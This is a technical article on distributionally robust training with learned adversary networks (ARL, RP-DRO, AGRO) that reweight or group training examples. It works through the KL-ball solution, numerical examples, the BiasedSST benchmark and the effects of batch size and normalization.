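# Learned adversaries in distributionally robust training

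## Why train a second network to choose the worst case

Distributionally robust training methods fit a model to the worst case in a set of possible data distributions, while ordinary training fits it to the average of the collected data. This matters when the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in the training set, as when a speaker has an accent that few of the recordings contain or a bird is photographed against an unusual background. Researchers from optimization mostly chose sets for which a formula gives the worst case. Since about 2020, some machine-learning researchers have instead trained a second neural network, the *adversary*, to pick the worst case while the first network, the *learner*, trains on the task.

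### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training goes by the name *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. Each training example is an input $x$ with a label $y$, and a loss $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ measures how badly a learner with parameters $\theta$ does on it. ERM solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat p}\ \ell(x,y;\theta),$$

where $\hat p$ is the training data treated as a distribution, with probability $1/n$ on each of its $n$ examples. Every example counts the same, so a subgroup (a part of the data, such as one label combined with one background) counts in proportion to its size, and a learner can fail on a small subgroup almost for free. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds to show this. Most waterbirds in it appear over water and most landbirds over land;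 of 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. After ERM training a standard image classifier got 97.3% of test images right on average, and 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

*Distributionally robust optimization*, or DRO, puts a maximum where ERM has an average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\,\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{q}$ averages over examples drawn from $q$, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the *uncertainty set*, the distributions from which the worst case is chosen (much of the optimization literature calls it the ambiguity set). If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distribution that the learner will meet in use, the inner maximum is an upper bound on the learner's expected loss on that distribution. This is the only guarantee, and its value depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig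 (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the set has to be large enough to contain the test distributions of interest, but that if it is too large it contains distributions on which no model could do well. The bound still holds when the set is too large, but the learner spends its training on those distributions.

The choice is easy when someone already knows which subgroups matter and has labelled every training example with its subgroup. Sagawa and colleagues took $\mathcal{Q}$ to be all mixtures of the subgroup distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The expected loss is linear in the mixture weights, so its maximum always falls on a single subgroup, and the problem becomes

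$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\ \ell(x,y;\theta).$$

*Group DRO* is usually judged by *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup the learner handles worst. When researchers run group DRO on the true subgroups only to see how well a method without subgroup labels might have done, they call it *oracle group DRO* and treat its score as a ceiling.

Group DRO does not always improve on ERM. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss near zero for every subgroup, including the worst, and leaves group DRO with almost no loss to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to tell blond hair from dark, ERM and group DRO both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy under standard settings. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly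 and raised group DRO to 86.7%. Any method that works by reweighting training examples has the same problem, whether or not it uses a second network.

Subgroup labels are often missing. Collecting demographic labels is expensive, ethically awkward and sometimes illegal. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) cites American credit rules, under which lenders must treat applicants fairly but generally may not ask for their race, religion or sex. Without labels, we need another way to define $\mathcal{Q}$.

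### Shifted distributions as weights on the training data

Most of the alternatives rest on one identity. Let $p$ be the training distribution and let $q$ be a shifted one that puts no probability where $p$ has none. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p}\,[\,r\,\ell\,],\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)},\qquad r\ge 0,\quad \mathbb{E}_{p}\,r=1.$$

The function $r$ is the *likelihood ratio*. An example with $r=3$ counts three times as much under $q$ as under the training distribution. The condition $\mathbb{E}_p\,r=1$ fixes the average weight at 1, so the weights cannot all grow at once. Picking a worst-case distribution is therefore the same as picking weights for the training examples.

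Something has to limit the weights, or the worst case would be the single example with the highest loss. The common limit is a bound on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\log\frac{q}{p}=\mathbb{E}_{p}\,[\,r\log r\,].$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is zero when the two distributions agree. As the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes, it is infinite whenever $q$ puts probability outside the support of $p$, so over a finite training set a KL limit allows only reweightings of that set. The distributions with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p)\le\kappa$ form a *nonparametric ball* of radius $\kappa$. It is nonparametric because no model produces the weights; each example has its own weight, which can change independently of the others.

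Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solved the inner maximization for this ball exactly. The derivation is short. Attach a price $\tau$ to the divergence and a multiplier $\lambda$ to the condition that the weights average one, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_p\,[\,r\ell-\tau\, r\log r+\lambda r\,].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero at each example gives $\ell-\tau(\log r+1)+\lambda=0$, so $\log r$ equals $\ell/\tau$ plus a constant. Normalizing removes the constant:

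$$r^{*}(x,y)=\frac{e^{\ell(x,y;\theta)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{p}\,e^{\ell/\tau}}.$$

The coefficient $\tau$ on the divergence penalty is called the *temperature*. The weights stay near one when $\tau$ is large and can become extreme when it is small. For a ball of fixed radius $\kappa$, $\tau$ is the value at which the divergence of the worst case equals $\kappa$. Once $\kappa$ reaches $\log(1/s)$, where $s$ is the share of the data that has the maximum loss, the worst case gives zero weight to the rest of the data.

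Substituting $r^{*}$ into the objective leaves a single minimization of $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{\ell/\tau}+\tau\kappa$ over $\theta$ and $\tau$ together. This avoids the problems that can arise in training a separate adversary, which largely explains why the KL ball became a standard tool.

In this formula, the weight $r^{*}$ depends on an example only through its loss, a weakness that learned adversaries are supposed to fix. Two examples with equal losses get equal weights, even if one is a typical member of a neglected subgroup and the other is mislabeled. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) suggest this may be why nonparametric methods did worse than learned adversaries in their experiments, especially when they added label noise.

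KL is not to blame in particular. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) works out the worst case for small balls under a whole family of divergences to which KL belongs, and finds to leading order

$$q_i\approx p_i\Big(1+c\,\big(\ell_i-\mathbb{E}_p\,\ell\big)\Big),$$

with one constant $c$ for all examples. The weight is a straight line in the loss. Another popular choice, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), takes the highest average loss over any part of the data that makes up at least a given fraction, which again ranks examples by loss alone. Balls built on transport distances are different, because they limit how far probability mass moves through the space of inputs. In *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026), for instance, the worst case spreads each training point over new points around it, and the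 density at a new point depends on the loss there and on the distance travelled. Even there, nothing in the set refers to subgroups.

### Eight examples

We can illustrate the problem with eight training examples, using invented losses and a temperature of $\tau=1$. Five are easy, with a loss of 0.1 each. Two belong to a minority subgroup that the learner handles badly, with a loss of 1.0 each. The last is mislabeled and has a loss of 3.0.

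Under the KL formula, each example's weight is proportional to $e^{\text{loss}}$. The five easy examples contribute $5\times1.105=5.53$, the minority pair $2\times2.718=5.44$, and the mislabelled example $20.09$. The mislabelled example gets about 65% of the total of 31.05, so the learner's next update depends mostly on a wrong label. The minority pair makes up 25% of the original data but gets 17.5% of the weight, so a procedure meant to protect neglected cases gives it less influence than ERM does.

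Changing the temperature does not help, because the pair's share peaks at about 26%, near $\tau=3.5$. Making the ball wide enough to contain the right answer does not help either. The right answer puts all its weight on the minority pair, and its divergence from the training data is $\log 4\approx1.39$. The worst case in a ball of that radius still puts about 85% of the weight on the mislabelled example and about 9% on the pair, because the maximum is taken over every distribution in the ball.

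Now limit the adversary. Let its weights depend only on whether an example belongs to the minority, so that it has two cells to weight, one with the two minority examples and one with the other six. All examples within a cell must share a weight. The same maximization, carried out over cells, gives each cell a total weight proportional to

$$(\text{number of examples in the cell})\times e^{(\text{mean loss in the cell})/\tau}.$$

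The large cell has a mean loss of $3.5/6\approx0.58$ and scores $6\times1.79=10.75$. The minority cell scores $2\times2.72=5.44$, so it now gets about 34% of the weight. The other 66% is split evenly among the large cell's six examples, so the mislabelled one gets about 11%.

Share of the total weight at $\tau=1$:

| | Training data (ERM) | KL ball | Adversary limited to two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
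| Five easy examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 55.3% |
| Two minority examples | 25.0% | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| One mislabelled example | 12.5% | 64.7% | 11.1% |

Averaging over the cell reduces the effect of the bad label, because a loss of 3.0 averaged with five losses of 0.1 gives an unremarkable mean. Lowering the temperature also has the desired effect on the limited adversary. At $\tau=0.25$ it puts about 64% of the weight on the minority pair and 6% on the mislabelled example, whereas the KL ball puts 99.9% on the mislabelled example.

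This illustration favours the adversary by giving it exactly the right distinction. Suppose its two cells had instead split the data by sentence length, and the long sentences were the mislabelled example and one easy one. The long cell would then have a mean loss of 1.55, the mislabelled example would get about 26% of the weight, and the minority pair would get about 16%, well below its share under ERM. Limiting the adversary helps when the limit matches the way the learner fails, but can hurt otherwise.

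In practice, a learned adversary isn't told which examples belong to a minority group. It is a model with its own parameters $\psi$ that takes an example, usually the input and its label, and outputs a weight or a probability. The weightings it can choose are limited by what the model can represent and learn. Lahoti and colleagues hope that errors on a neglected subgroup tend to cluster in a region that a simple function of inputs and labels can identify, while outliers from label noise are scattered. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong develop a related statistical idea in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*. They let the weights depend on the input but not the label, and restrict the weighting function to a class $\mathcal{H}$ small enough to estimate from data, such as smooth functions. Using a learned adversary amounts to choosing a neural network's functions as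 the class.

A limited adversary is meant to give extra weight to neglected subgroups rather than noisy labels, but this depends on the data and can fail in two ways. First, the noise can be systematic. If annotators consistently misread one dialect, their errors form the kind of describable region that a limited adversary will pick out, and the learner will give extra weight to wrong labels. Second, the adversary's inputs may not reveal a neglected subgroup, which then gets extra weight only by accident.

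### A test bed with a known flaw

Checking whether a learned adversary finds the right subgroup is easiest when researchers have planted that subgroup in the data. Michel and colleagues did this in their 2021 paper with a dataset called BiasedSST, which appears in much of the evidence on these methods. They started from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and added the meaningless prefix "so ," to 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones. For example, "I hated this movie" becomes "so , I hated this movie", which has the same sentiment.

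The label and the prefix together define four subgroups. Negative sentences with the prefix and positive sentences without it make up about 95% of the data. A classifier that ignored the review and looked only for "so ," would score about 95% on average and 0% on the other two subgroups. The ERM learner in the 2021 experiments came very close to that, with about 95% average accuracy and about 2% worst-group accuracy.

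The training and validation data both have the 95-to-5 skew. In the test data, the prefix appears on half the sentences of each class so that every subgroup has enough examples for a usable accuracy figure. The reported average weights the four subgroup accuracies by their training proportions. Because the validation set is skewed, anyone who picks a model by its average validation accuracy will pick one that relies on the prefix.

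The main text of the 2022 paper by Michel and colleagues describes the correlation the other way round, with "so ," attached to positive labels. This looks like a slip, because in the appendix, positive sentences with the prefix are an under-represented group that makes up only 2.5% of the training data, which fits the 2021 construction.

The design of BiasedSST favours learned adversaries. The neglected subgroups differ from the rest by the label and one token at the start of the sentence, which any text model can detect. Few real subgroups are so easy to identify. Success on BiasedSST shows that a method can find a planted pattern without focusing on individual difficult sentences. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for a dialect or a rare medical condition, where the pattern is diffuse and the subgroup labels used for scoring may be unreliable.

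### From the idea to a training run

The first design choice is what the adversary produces. In Lahoti and colleagues' method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the adversary is a network that outputs a weight for each training example. The 2021 method of Michel and colleagues, parametric DRO (P-DRO), uses a generative model, in their case a language model that assigns a probability to each sentence and label. An example's weight is that probability divided by the probability the same model assigned before adversarial training began. Their 2022 method, RP-DRO, again uses a network that outputs the weight directly, as a likelihood ratio. An adversary can also produce new examples, so that it isn't limited to reweighting the training set, but it may then produce examples that could never occur.

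The adversary's size and form determine which patterns it can weight separately. An adversary with too little capacity cannot isolate the subgroup, while one with too much can single out individual examples, which brings it closer to the ball. On small tabular datasets, Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary, the simplest option.

The two models have to train together, usually by taking simultaneous gradient steps that lower the weighted loss in $\theta$ and raise it in $\psi$. This procedure isn't guaranteed to converge when the models are neural networks, and P-DRO without any constraint on the adversary consistently diverged even on a two-dimensional toy problem. Much of the engineering in these papers is meant to prevent this divergence.

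Training also requires choosing when to stop and which settings to keep. Average validation loss is the wrong criterion, as results on BiasedSST show. Worst-group validation accuracy requires subgroup labels, and the adversary was used because those were missing. The practical substitute is to score each saved learner against the adversaries saved during training.

The final measurement needs subgroup labels, at least on a test set. Comparing the learned adversary with a KL ball isolates the adversary's contribution, provided both are tuned with the same care and stopped by the same rule. ERM serves as the lower reference point and oracle group DRO as the upper one.

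## Building an adversary that reweights training examples

A reweighting adversary has a network that scores each training example and a rule that turns the scores in a batch into weights. ARL and RP-DRO can use the same network, so they differ mostly in the rule. The learner trains almost as usual, except that it minimizes a weighted average of the losses.

### The ARL weights

In ARL the adversary is a feed-forward network $f_\psi(x,y)$ that ends in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any real number into the range from 0 to 1. A high output marks a region of inputs and labels where the learner makes large errors. Lahoti and colleagues convert the outputs into weights by

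$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_\psi(x_j,y_j)},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset or the current batch. The two networks then play

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\psi\ \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

Each part of the weight formula prevents a particular failure. Without normalization, the maximization has no solution because the adversary can always double the objective by doubling every weight, and the growing weights can make the gradients explode. A negative weight would reward the learner for getting an example wrong, which destabilizes training. The added 1 keeps every weight above zero, so every example stays in training.

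The formula also fixes how strong the adversary can get. The fractions $f_i/\sum f_j$ sum to 1, so the weights sum to $n+n=2n$ and average 2, whatever the network outputs. Dividing the objective by $n$ gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_i\ell_i \;=\; \frac1n\sum_i \ell_i \;+\; \sum_i \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}\,\ell_i .$$

The first term is the ERM loss, and the second is the average loss under a distribution that the adversary produces. ARL therefore trains the learner on an even mixture of the training data and the adversary's distribution. Each example's share of the total weight is $\lambda_i/2n$, which is at least $1/2n$, or half its share under uniform weighting. ARL's gradients are also about twice as large as those of ERM, so comparing the two under plain gradient descent at a shared learning rate requires halving ARL's weights.

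Nothing comparable limits the weights from above. Only the ratios between outputs matter, so outputs of 0.01 and 0.0001 give the same weights as 1 and 0.01, and a single example can reach a weight close to $n+1$. ARL has no KL penalty and no temperature either. Write $A$ for the adversary's term, $\sum f_i\ell_i/\sum f_j$. Its derivative with respect to one output is

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial f_i}=\frac{\ell_i-A}{\sum_j f_j},$$

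so a gradient step raises the output wherever the loss exceeds $A$ and lowers it everywhere else. If the adversary could set each output separately, this would continue until the single highest-loss example held the adversary's entire half of the weight. The network's inability to set outputs separately is what prevents this, and it helps to explain why a linear adversary did best on Lahoti and colleagues' small datasets.

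Training alternates between the two networks. The learner, which had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units in these experiments, takes a step to lower the weighted loss with the example weights held fixed. The adversary then takes a step to raise the same loss with the learner held fixed. Only the learner is used after training.

On Adult, a set of American census records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, ARL learned weights that fell into two clusters, one near 1 and one near 4. Since the average weight is 2, roughly a third of the examples must have been in the upper cluster. Lahoti and colleagues found misclassified people there, as expected, but also all the high earners, even those the learner classified correctly. High earners make up 23% of the data. The adversary had evidently learned to rely on the label, partly to correct for class imbalance.

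### A likelihood ratio with a KL penalty

For RP-DRO, Michel and colleagues define the likelihood ratio by

$$r_\psi(x,y)\propto e^{f_\psi(x,y)},$$

where the score $f_\psi$ can be any real number. The exponential keeps the ratio positive, so the network needs no sigmoid. In their experiments the adversary was a copy of the learner's architecture without its final softmax, the layer that turns scores into probabilities. They used a recurrent text model on BiasedSST and a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on photographs. With BERT, a larger language model, as the learner, they used the smaller DistilBERT as the adversary to save computation. They name the cost of training this second network as the method's main drawback.

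Because $r_\psi$ is a likelihood ratio, it must average 1 over the training distribution. The direct way to ensure this is to divide each $e^{f}$ by its average over the whole training set. That would require running the adversary on every training example at every step, which takes too much computation for a neural network, so Michel and colleagues tried two approximations that use only the current batch.

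**Self-normalization** leaves the ratios alone and penalizes a batch whose average strays from 1:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i} r_i\,\ell_i\;-\;\beta\Big(\log\frac1n\sum_{i} r_i\Big)^2 .$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is awkward to set. If it is small, the adversary can raise its objective by inflating the ratios, because multiplying every ratio by $m$ multiplies the weighted loss by $m$, while the penalty that $\beta$ scales grows only with $(\log m)^2$. RP-DRO also subtracts a KL penalty, which eventually stops the growth. But at a temperature of 0.1 and a loss of 1 on every example, the ratios would grow to an average of about 8,000 with the KL penalty alone.

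A very large $\beta$ causes the opposite problem. Michel and colleagues treat ERM as the case $\beta=\infty$. If every possible batch must average exactly 1, swapping one example for another can't change a batch's total, so all the ratios must be equal, as in ERM. A large $\beta$ therefore penalizes differences the adversary should keep, since a batch with several minority examples should have a larger total than a batch with none.

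**Batch-level normalization** divides by the batch total, which makes the weights a softmax over the batch. With $f_i$ for the adversary's score on example $i$, they are

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_1}+\dots+e^{f_n}} .$$

These weights sum to 1 in every batch, and $n\tilde r_i$ takes the place of the likelihood ratio. The batch objective, which the learner minimizes and the adversary maximizes, is

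$$\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde r_i\,\ell_i\;-\;\tau\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde r_i\log\tilde r_i .$$

The second sum isn't quite a KL divergence. The divergence of the weights from uniform weights on the batch is

$$\sum_i\tilde r_i\log\frac{\tilde r_i}{1/n}=\sum_i\tilde r_i\log\tilde r_i+\log n ,$$

so the two differ by $\log n$. A constant has no gradient, and training goes the same way with either version. It matters only when someone compares the value with a threshold on the KL divergence, as one of the stopping rules does, and then the $\log n$ has to go back in.

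Both networks update on the same batch at the same time. If the adversary could set each score freely, its best weights would be

$$\tilde r_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\tau},$$

which is the KL-ball solution of Hu and Hong, applied within the batch. RP-DRO gives different weights from the ball only to the extent that its network does not reach this optimum.

### One batch of four

Suppose a batch has four examples, three with a loss of 0.2 and one with a loss of 1.4, and each adversary has picked out the high-loss example.

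If ARL's adversary outputs 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 for four examples, the outputs sum to 1.4. The first three examples each get a weight of $1+4\times0.2/1.4=1.57$, and the fourth gets $1+4\times0.8/1.4=3.29$. If the RP-DRO scores are 0, 0, 0 and 2, their exponentials are 1, 1, 1 and 7.39, which sum to 10.39. The first three examples each get a weight of $1/10.39=0.096$, and the fourth gets $7.39/10.39=0.71$.

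| | Weight, ordinary example | Weight, fourth example | Fourth example's share | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.50 |
| ARL | 1.57 | 3.29 | 41% | 0.69 |
| RP-DRO | 0.096 | 0.71 | 71% | 1.05 |

The last column shows ARL's objective divided by its total weight and omits RP-DRO's KL term, so that the rows are comparable. The KL divergence of the RP-DRO weights from uniform weights is 0.47, or $-0.92$ before adding $\log 4$.

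The difference between 41% and 71% comes partly from the scores chosen for the example and partly from the weighting rules. ARL always spreads half the weight evenly across the examples, so even outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give the fourth example only 62.5%. RP-DRO has no such limit. The optimal gap between two examples' scores is the difference in their losses divided by the temperature, so the scores of 0 and 2 are optimal at $\tau=0.6$. At $\tau=0.1$ the optimal gap would be 12, and the fourth example would get 99.998% of the weight.

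Michel and colleagues searched over temperatures of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. At three of these four settings, an adversary that reached its optimum on this batch would put almost no weight on the three ordinary examples. The KL penalty therefore restrains the weights less than its place in the objective suggests. The weights stay moderate mostly because the network has limited ability to tell examples apart and takes only one step for each step of the learner.

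Without the softmax, the ratios in the same batch are 1, 1, 1 and 7.39, with an average of 2.60, and the squared log penalty for self-normalization is 0.91 at $\beta=1$. The adversary can remove all of this penalty by lowering every score by 0.95, which changes the ratios to 0.38 and 2.85 but keeps their proportions the same. The penalty therefore sets the overall level of the weights, while $\tau$ and the network determine how uneven they are.

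### Comparing the two normalizations

Michel and colleagues compared the two approaches on BiasedSST at $\tau=0.1$, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.001 to 10. Batch-level normalization gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than the best value of $\beta$. They repeated the comparison with a different stopping rule, keeping the learner with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires subgroup labels. The differences shrank, and batch-level normalization matched the best $\beta$.

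Some of batch-level normalization's advantage therefore comes from working better with the label-free stopping rule, which scores each saved learner against the saved adversaries. One possible reason is that adversaries whose weights have different totals don't give comparable scores, though Michel and colleagues don't test this. The practical case for batch-level normalization is that it does at least as well with one fewer setting to tune. Tuning $\beta$ without subgroup labels would also require relying on the stopping rule, which works less well with self-normalization. All of this evidence comes from one small dataset.

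### How large the batch has to be

Batch-level normalization also has a drawback, because it makes an example's weight depend on which other examples share its batch. With a batch size of one, every example gets a weight of 1, so RP-DRO becomes ERM.

Between the extremes, the bias shrinks as the batch grows. Suppose a subgroup makes up 5% of the data and the adversary's scores give each member 19 times the weight of any other example. Over the full dataset, the subgroup would hold half the weight. But a batch of four contains no member of the subgroup 81% of the time, and the softmax then gives all the weight to other examples. Averaged over batches, the subgroup's share is 16% for batches of 4, 35% for batches of 16 and 46% for batches of 64. Small batches therefore weaken the adversary and pull training toward ERM.

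Michel and colleagues measured the effect on BiasedSST with $\tau=0.1$ and three runs per setting (means and standard deviations, in percent):

| Batch size | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5 ± 2.4 | 92.3 ± 0.8 |
| 8 | 38.1 ± 2.1 | 91.6 ± 0.5 |
| 16 | 41.7 ± 3.5 | 91.2 ± 0.3 |
| 32 | 42.3 ± 0.7 | 89.8 ± 1.4 |
| 64 | 44.2 ± 6.8 | 88.3 ± 2.3 |
| 128 | 42.3 ± 7.9 | 88.2 ± 2.0 |
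| 64 (ERM) | 33.0 ± 2.3 | 92.4 ± 0.4 |

They conclude that batches of 16 or more are good enough. That seems a fair reading, but the worst-group figures are noisy, and three runs are too few to distinguish 41.7 from 44.2. The average accuracy is more informative. It falls steadily as the batch grows, from almost the ERM level at a batch size of 4 to about four points below it at 128, as one would expect if larger batches let the adversary act closer to its intended strength. The right batch size also depends on how small the subgroup is. Each neglected subgroup in BiasedSST is about 2.5% of the data, but a subgroup of 0.1% would be missing from most batches of 128.

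Worst-group accuracy in the ERM row is 32.97%, but ERM's figure on the same dataset is 2.15% in the paper's main results. Michel and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely cause is the stopping rule. They kept the learner with the best worst-group validation accuracy in their label-noise experiment and one of their normalization comparisons, but they don't name a rule for the batch-size experiment. Such a rule can change ERM's score a great deal. In their 2021 paper, Michel and colleagues trained ERM on a collection of tweets labelled for toxicity, and selection with subgroup labels raised its worst-group accuracy from 19.57% to 34.07% while its average accuracy fell by almost three points. ERM's average accuracy on BiasedSST is also lower in the batch-size experiment, at 92.4% against 95.1% in the main results.

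This explanation doesn't account for RP-DRO, which a more favourable rule should also have helped. RP-DRO reached only 44.2% at a batch size of 64, below the 50.7% in the main results. The fixed temperature may be the reason, since the main results came from a search over $\tau$. Until someone reruns the experiment, the batch-size figures are usable for comparing batch sizes but are a poor guide to RP-DRO's gain over ERM, which is about 11 points in this experiment and 48 in the main one.

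In theory for a simpler adversary, the sample size also matters mainly for the adversary. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) studies an adversary that assigns weights to subgroups known in advance, with a learner whose loss is convex. The analysis bounds the final error by the sum of the two players' average *regrets*, where a player's regret measures how much worse its choices did over the rounds than the best fixed choice. The number of examples drawn per round directly affects the adversary's regret and has no effect on the learner's. A larger sample gives the adversary a better estimate of where the losses are, and this also holds for neural networks, although they fall outside the paper's assumptions.

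### Assigning subgroups in place of weights

ARL and RP-DRO weight each example individually, so they don't explicitly identify which examples belong together. In *AGRO* (adversarial group discovery for distributionally robust optimization), Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) built an adversary that sorts the training examples into subgroups, and used a version of group DRO for the weighting.

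The adversary, which they call the grouper, is a small network with two layers and a softmax over $m$ subgroups. For example $i$ it outputs probabilities $P_{i,g}$ of belonging to each subgroup $g$, so an example can belong partly to several. The learner's step ranks the subgroups by loss. The worst ones, up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, get a weight of $1/\alpha$, and the rest get 0.1. An example's weight in the learner's update is therefore

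$$w_i=\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,P_{i,g},$$

where $q_g$ is the weight of subgroup $g$. Suppose that in the batch of four the grouper puts the fourth example in subgroup A with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Subgroup A then holds 30% of the batch. With $\alpha=0.3$ the ordinary examples get $0.1\times3.33+0.9\times0.1=0.42$ and the fourth gets 3.01, or about 70% of the total. AGRO can thus reproduce the RP-DRO weights almost exactly. It differs in that all the weights must pass through $m$ shared categories.

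The grouper is supposed to find the assignment that makes the worst subgroup's loss as high as possible, but optimizing this directly fails. Because losses are never negative, the grouper can raise a heavily weighted subgroup's total by moving every example into it, which turns the method back into ERM. Paranjape and colleagues therefore reverse the weights for this step, multiplying the loss of the worst subgroups by $\alpha$ and that of the others by 1, and then maximize the sum. Under these weights the gradient moves examples out of the currently worst subgroups into the others, and moves high-loss examples fastest. This spreads the difficult examples around, which isn't obviously the same as maximizing the worst subgroup's loss. Paranjape and colleagues state the reversal without deriving it.

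Reversing the weights alone doesn't prevent the collapse. A randomly initialized grouper still ended up putting all examples in one subgroup, so Paranjape and colleagues first train it for 10 epochs to imitate the clusters found by DOMINO, an existing method that groups examples by their representation, label and predicted label. Although the method is described as a repeated game, its schedule is short. The learner trains briefly with random subgroups, which amounts to training a weak ERM model. Then the grouper trains, and the learner trains again for as long as a strong ERM model would. More rounds brought no further gain and took a lot of computation, since each requires recomputing the grouper's inputs.

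In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On contradictions that contain a negation word, the known weak spot, ERM got 74.0% and Group DRO on the DOMINO clusters got 76.8%. Adversarial training of the grouper raised this to 79.2%, and adding features from a pretrained model raised it to 80.6%. Clustering errors once and leaving the clusters fixed therefore gave much of the benefit.

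The main advantage of subgroups over individual weights is that people can inspect them. Paranjape and colleagues showed annotators four members of a discovered subgroup and asked which of two further examples belonged with them. The annotators chose correctly 70.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One subgroup on MultiNLI consisted of contradictions containing antonyms, a shortcut nobody had labelled beforehand.

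Paranjape and colleagues describe AGRO as fully unsupervised, and they choose the final model by its accuracy on the worst subgroups the grouper discovered. However, according to their appendix, they tuned $\alpha$ for each dataset using accuracy on the worst known group, which requires the group labels the method is supposed to do without.

### What the adversary receives as input

All three adversaries receive the label as well as the input, which affects the failures they can find. An adversary that receives only $x$ must give the same weight to every example with the same input, whatever its label. It can change how often each kind of input appears but not the relation between inputs and labels, a restriction known as *covariate shift*. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong impose this restriction on their weights, and so do Michel and colleagues in the toy problem of their 2021 paper, where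 the adversary models only the position of the points.

The argument for giving the adversary only the input $x$ is label noise. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of a certain kind of sentence at random, and the learner has correctly settled on probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two labels. The correctly labelled sentences have a loss of 0.105 and the mislabelled ones 2.303. An unrestricted adversary that receives the label, at $\tau=1$, gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{\text{loss}}$, which is $1/0.9$ for the correct labels and $1/0.1$ for the wrong ones. Since 90% of the labels are correct and 10% are wrong, the two groups end up with equal total weight, and the learner trains as if each label were equally likely to be right or wrong. An adversary that receives only $x$ can't do this, because it has to weight both groups alike.

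The argument for giving the adversary the label is that neglected subgroups often depend on it. In BiasedSST, one such subgroup is the positive reviews that begin with "so ,". An adversary that detects only the prefix would mostly add weight to negative reviews, which have the prefix far more often and which the learner already gets right. To find the subgroup from $x$ alone, the adversary would have to infer the review's sentiment, which is the learner's own task. With the label as input, it only has to recognize the combination of prefix and label. Michel and colleagues examined the validation examples that RP-DRO weighted most heavily after one epoch. This subgroup made up 26% of the top tenth by weight, compared with 9% of the tenth with the highest loss and 2.5% of the training data.

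Lahoti and colleagues tested the adversary's inputs directly. They measured *AUC*, the chance that the learner ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, for the smallest of the protected groups defined by race and sex. Besides Adult, they used LSAC, which covers passing the bar exam, and COMPAS, which covers re-arrest. They averaged the figures over ten runs.

| Adversary's input | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
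|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary (ERM) | 0.875 | 0.824 | 0.774 |
| Race and sex | 0.879 | 0.846 | 0.768 |
| Race, sex and label | 0.907 | 0.845 | 0.771 |
| Race, sex, label and other features | 0.932 | 0.838 | 0.778 |
| Label and other features (standard ARL) | 0.942 | 0.832 | 0.785 |

Lahoti and colleagues call access to the label crucial. The results for the Adult dataset support this. An adversary that sees race, sex and the label improves on ERM there, and most of that gain comes from adding the label. Only 23% of the people in Adult are high earners, and an adversary without the label can't raise their weight within a group. On the other two datasets, the label made almost no difference to the smallest group. Lahoti and colleagues did not run an adversary on the other features without the label, which would have directly tested $x$ alone against $x$ and $y$.

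Of these adversaries, AGRO's grouper receives the most information about each example. Its inputs are a general-purpose representation of $x$ from a pretrained model, a representation from a model trained on the task, the label, and the class probabilities predicted by ERM models. A model that fits its training data perfectly makes no errors there for the grouper to learn from, so Paranjape and colleagues split the data into parts and predict each part with models trained only on the others.

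The grouper receives each example's label and predicted probabilities, so it can compute the ERM loss, the same information that leads a KL-ball adversary to upweight mislabelled examples. A mislabelled example appears as a confident prediction that disagrees with the label, and the grouper could collect such examples into one subgroup. Its protection against noise therefore depends on its small size and the limited number of subgroups. GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters examples partly by their loss, scored well below ERM on MultiNLI, and Paranjape and colleagues suspect it overfitted to subgroups with noisy labels.

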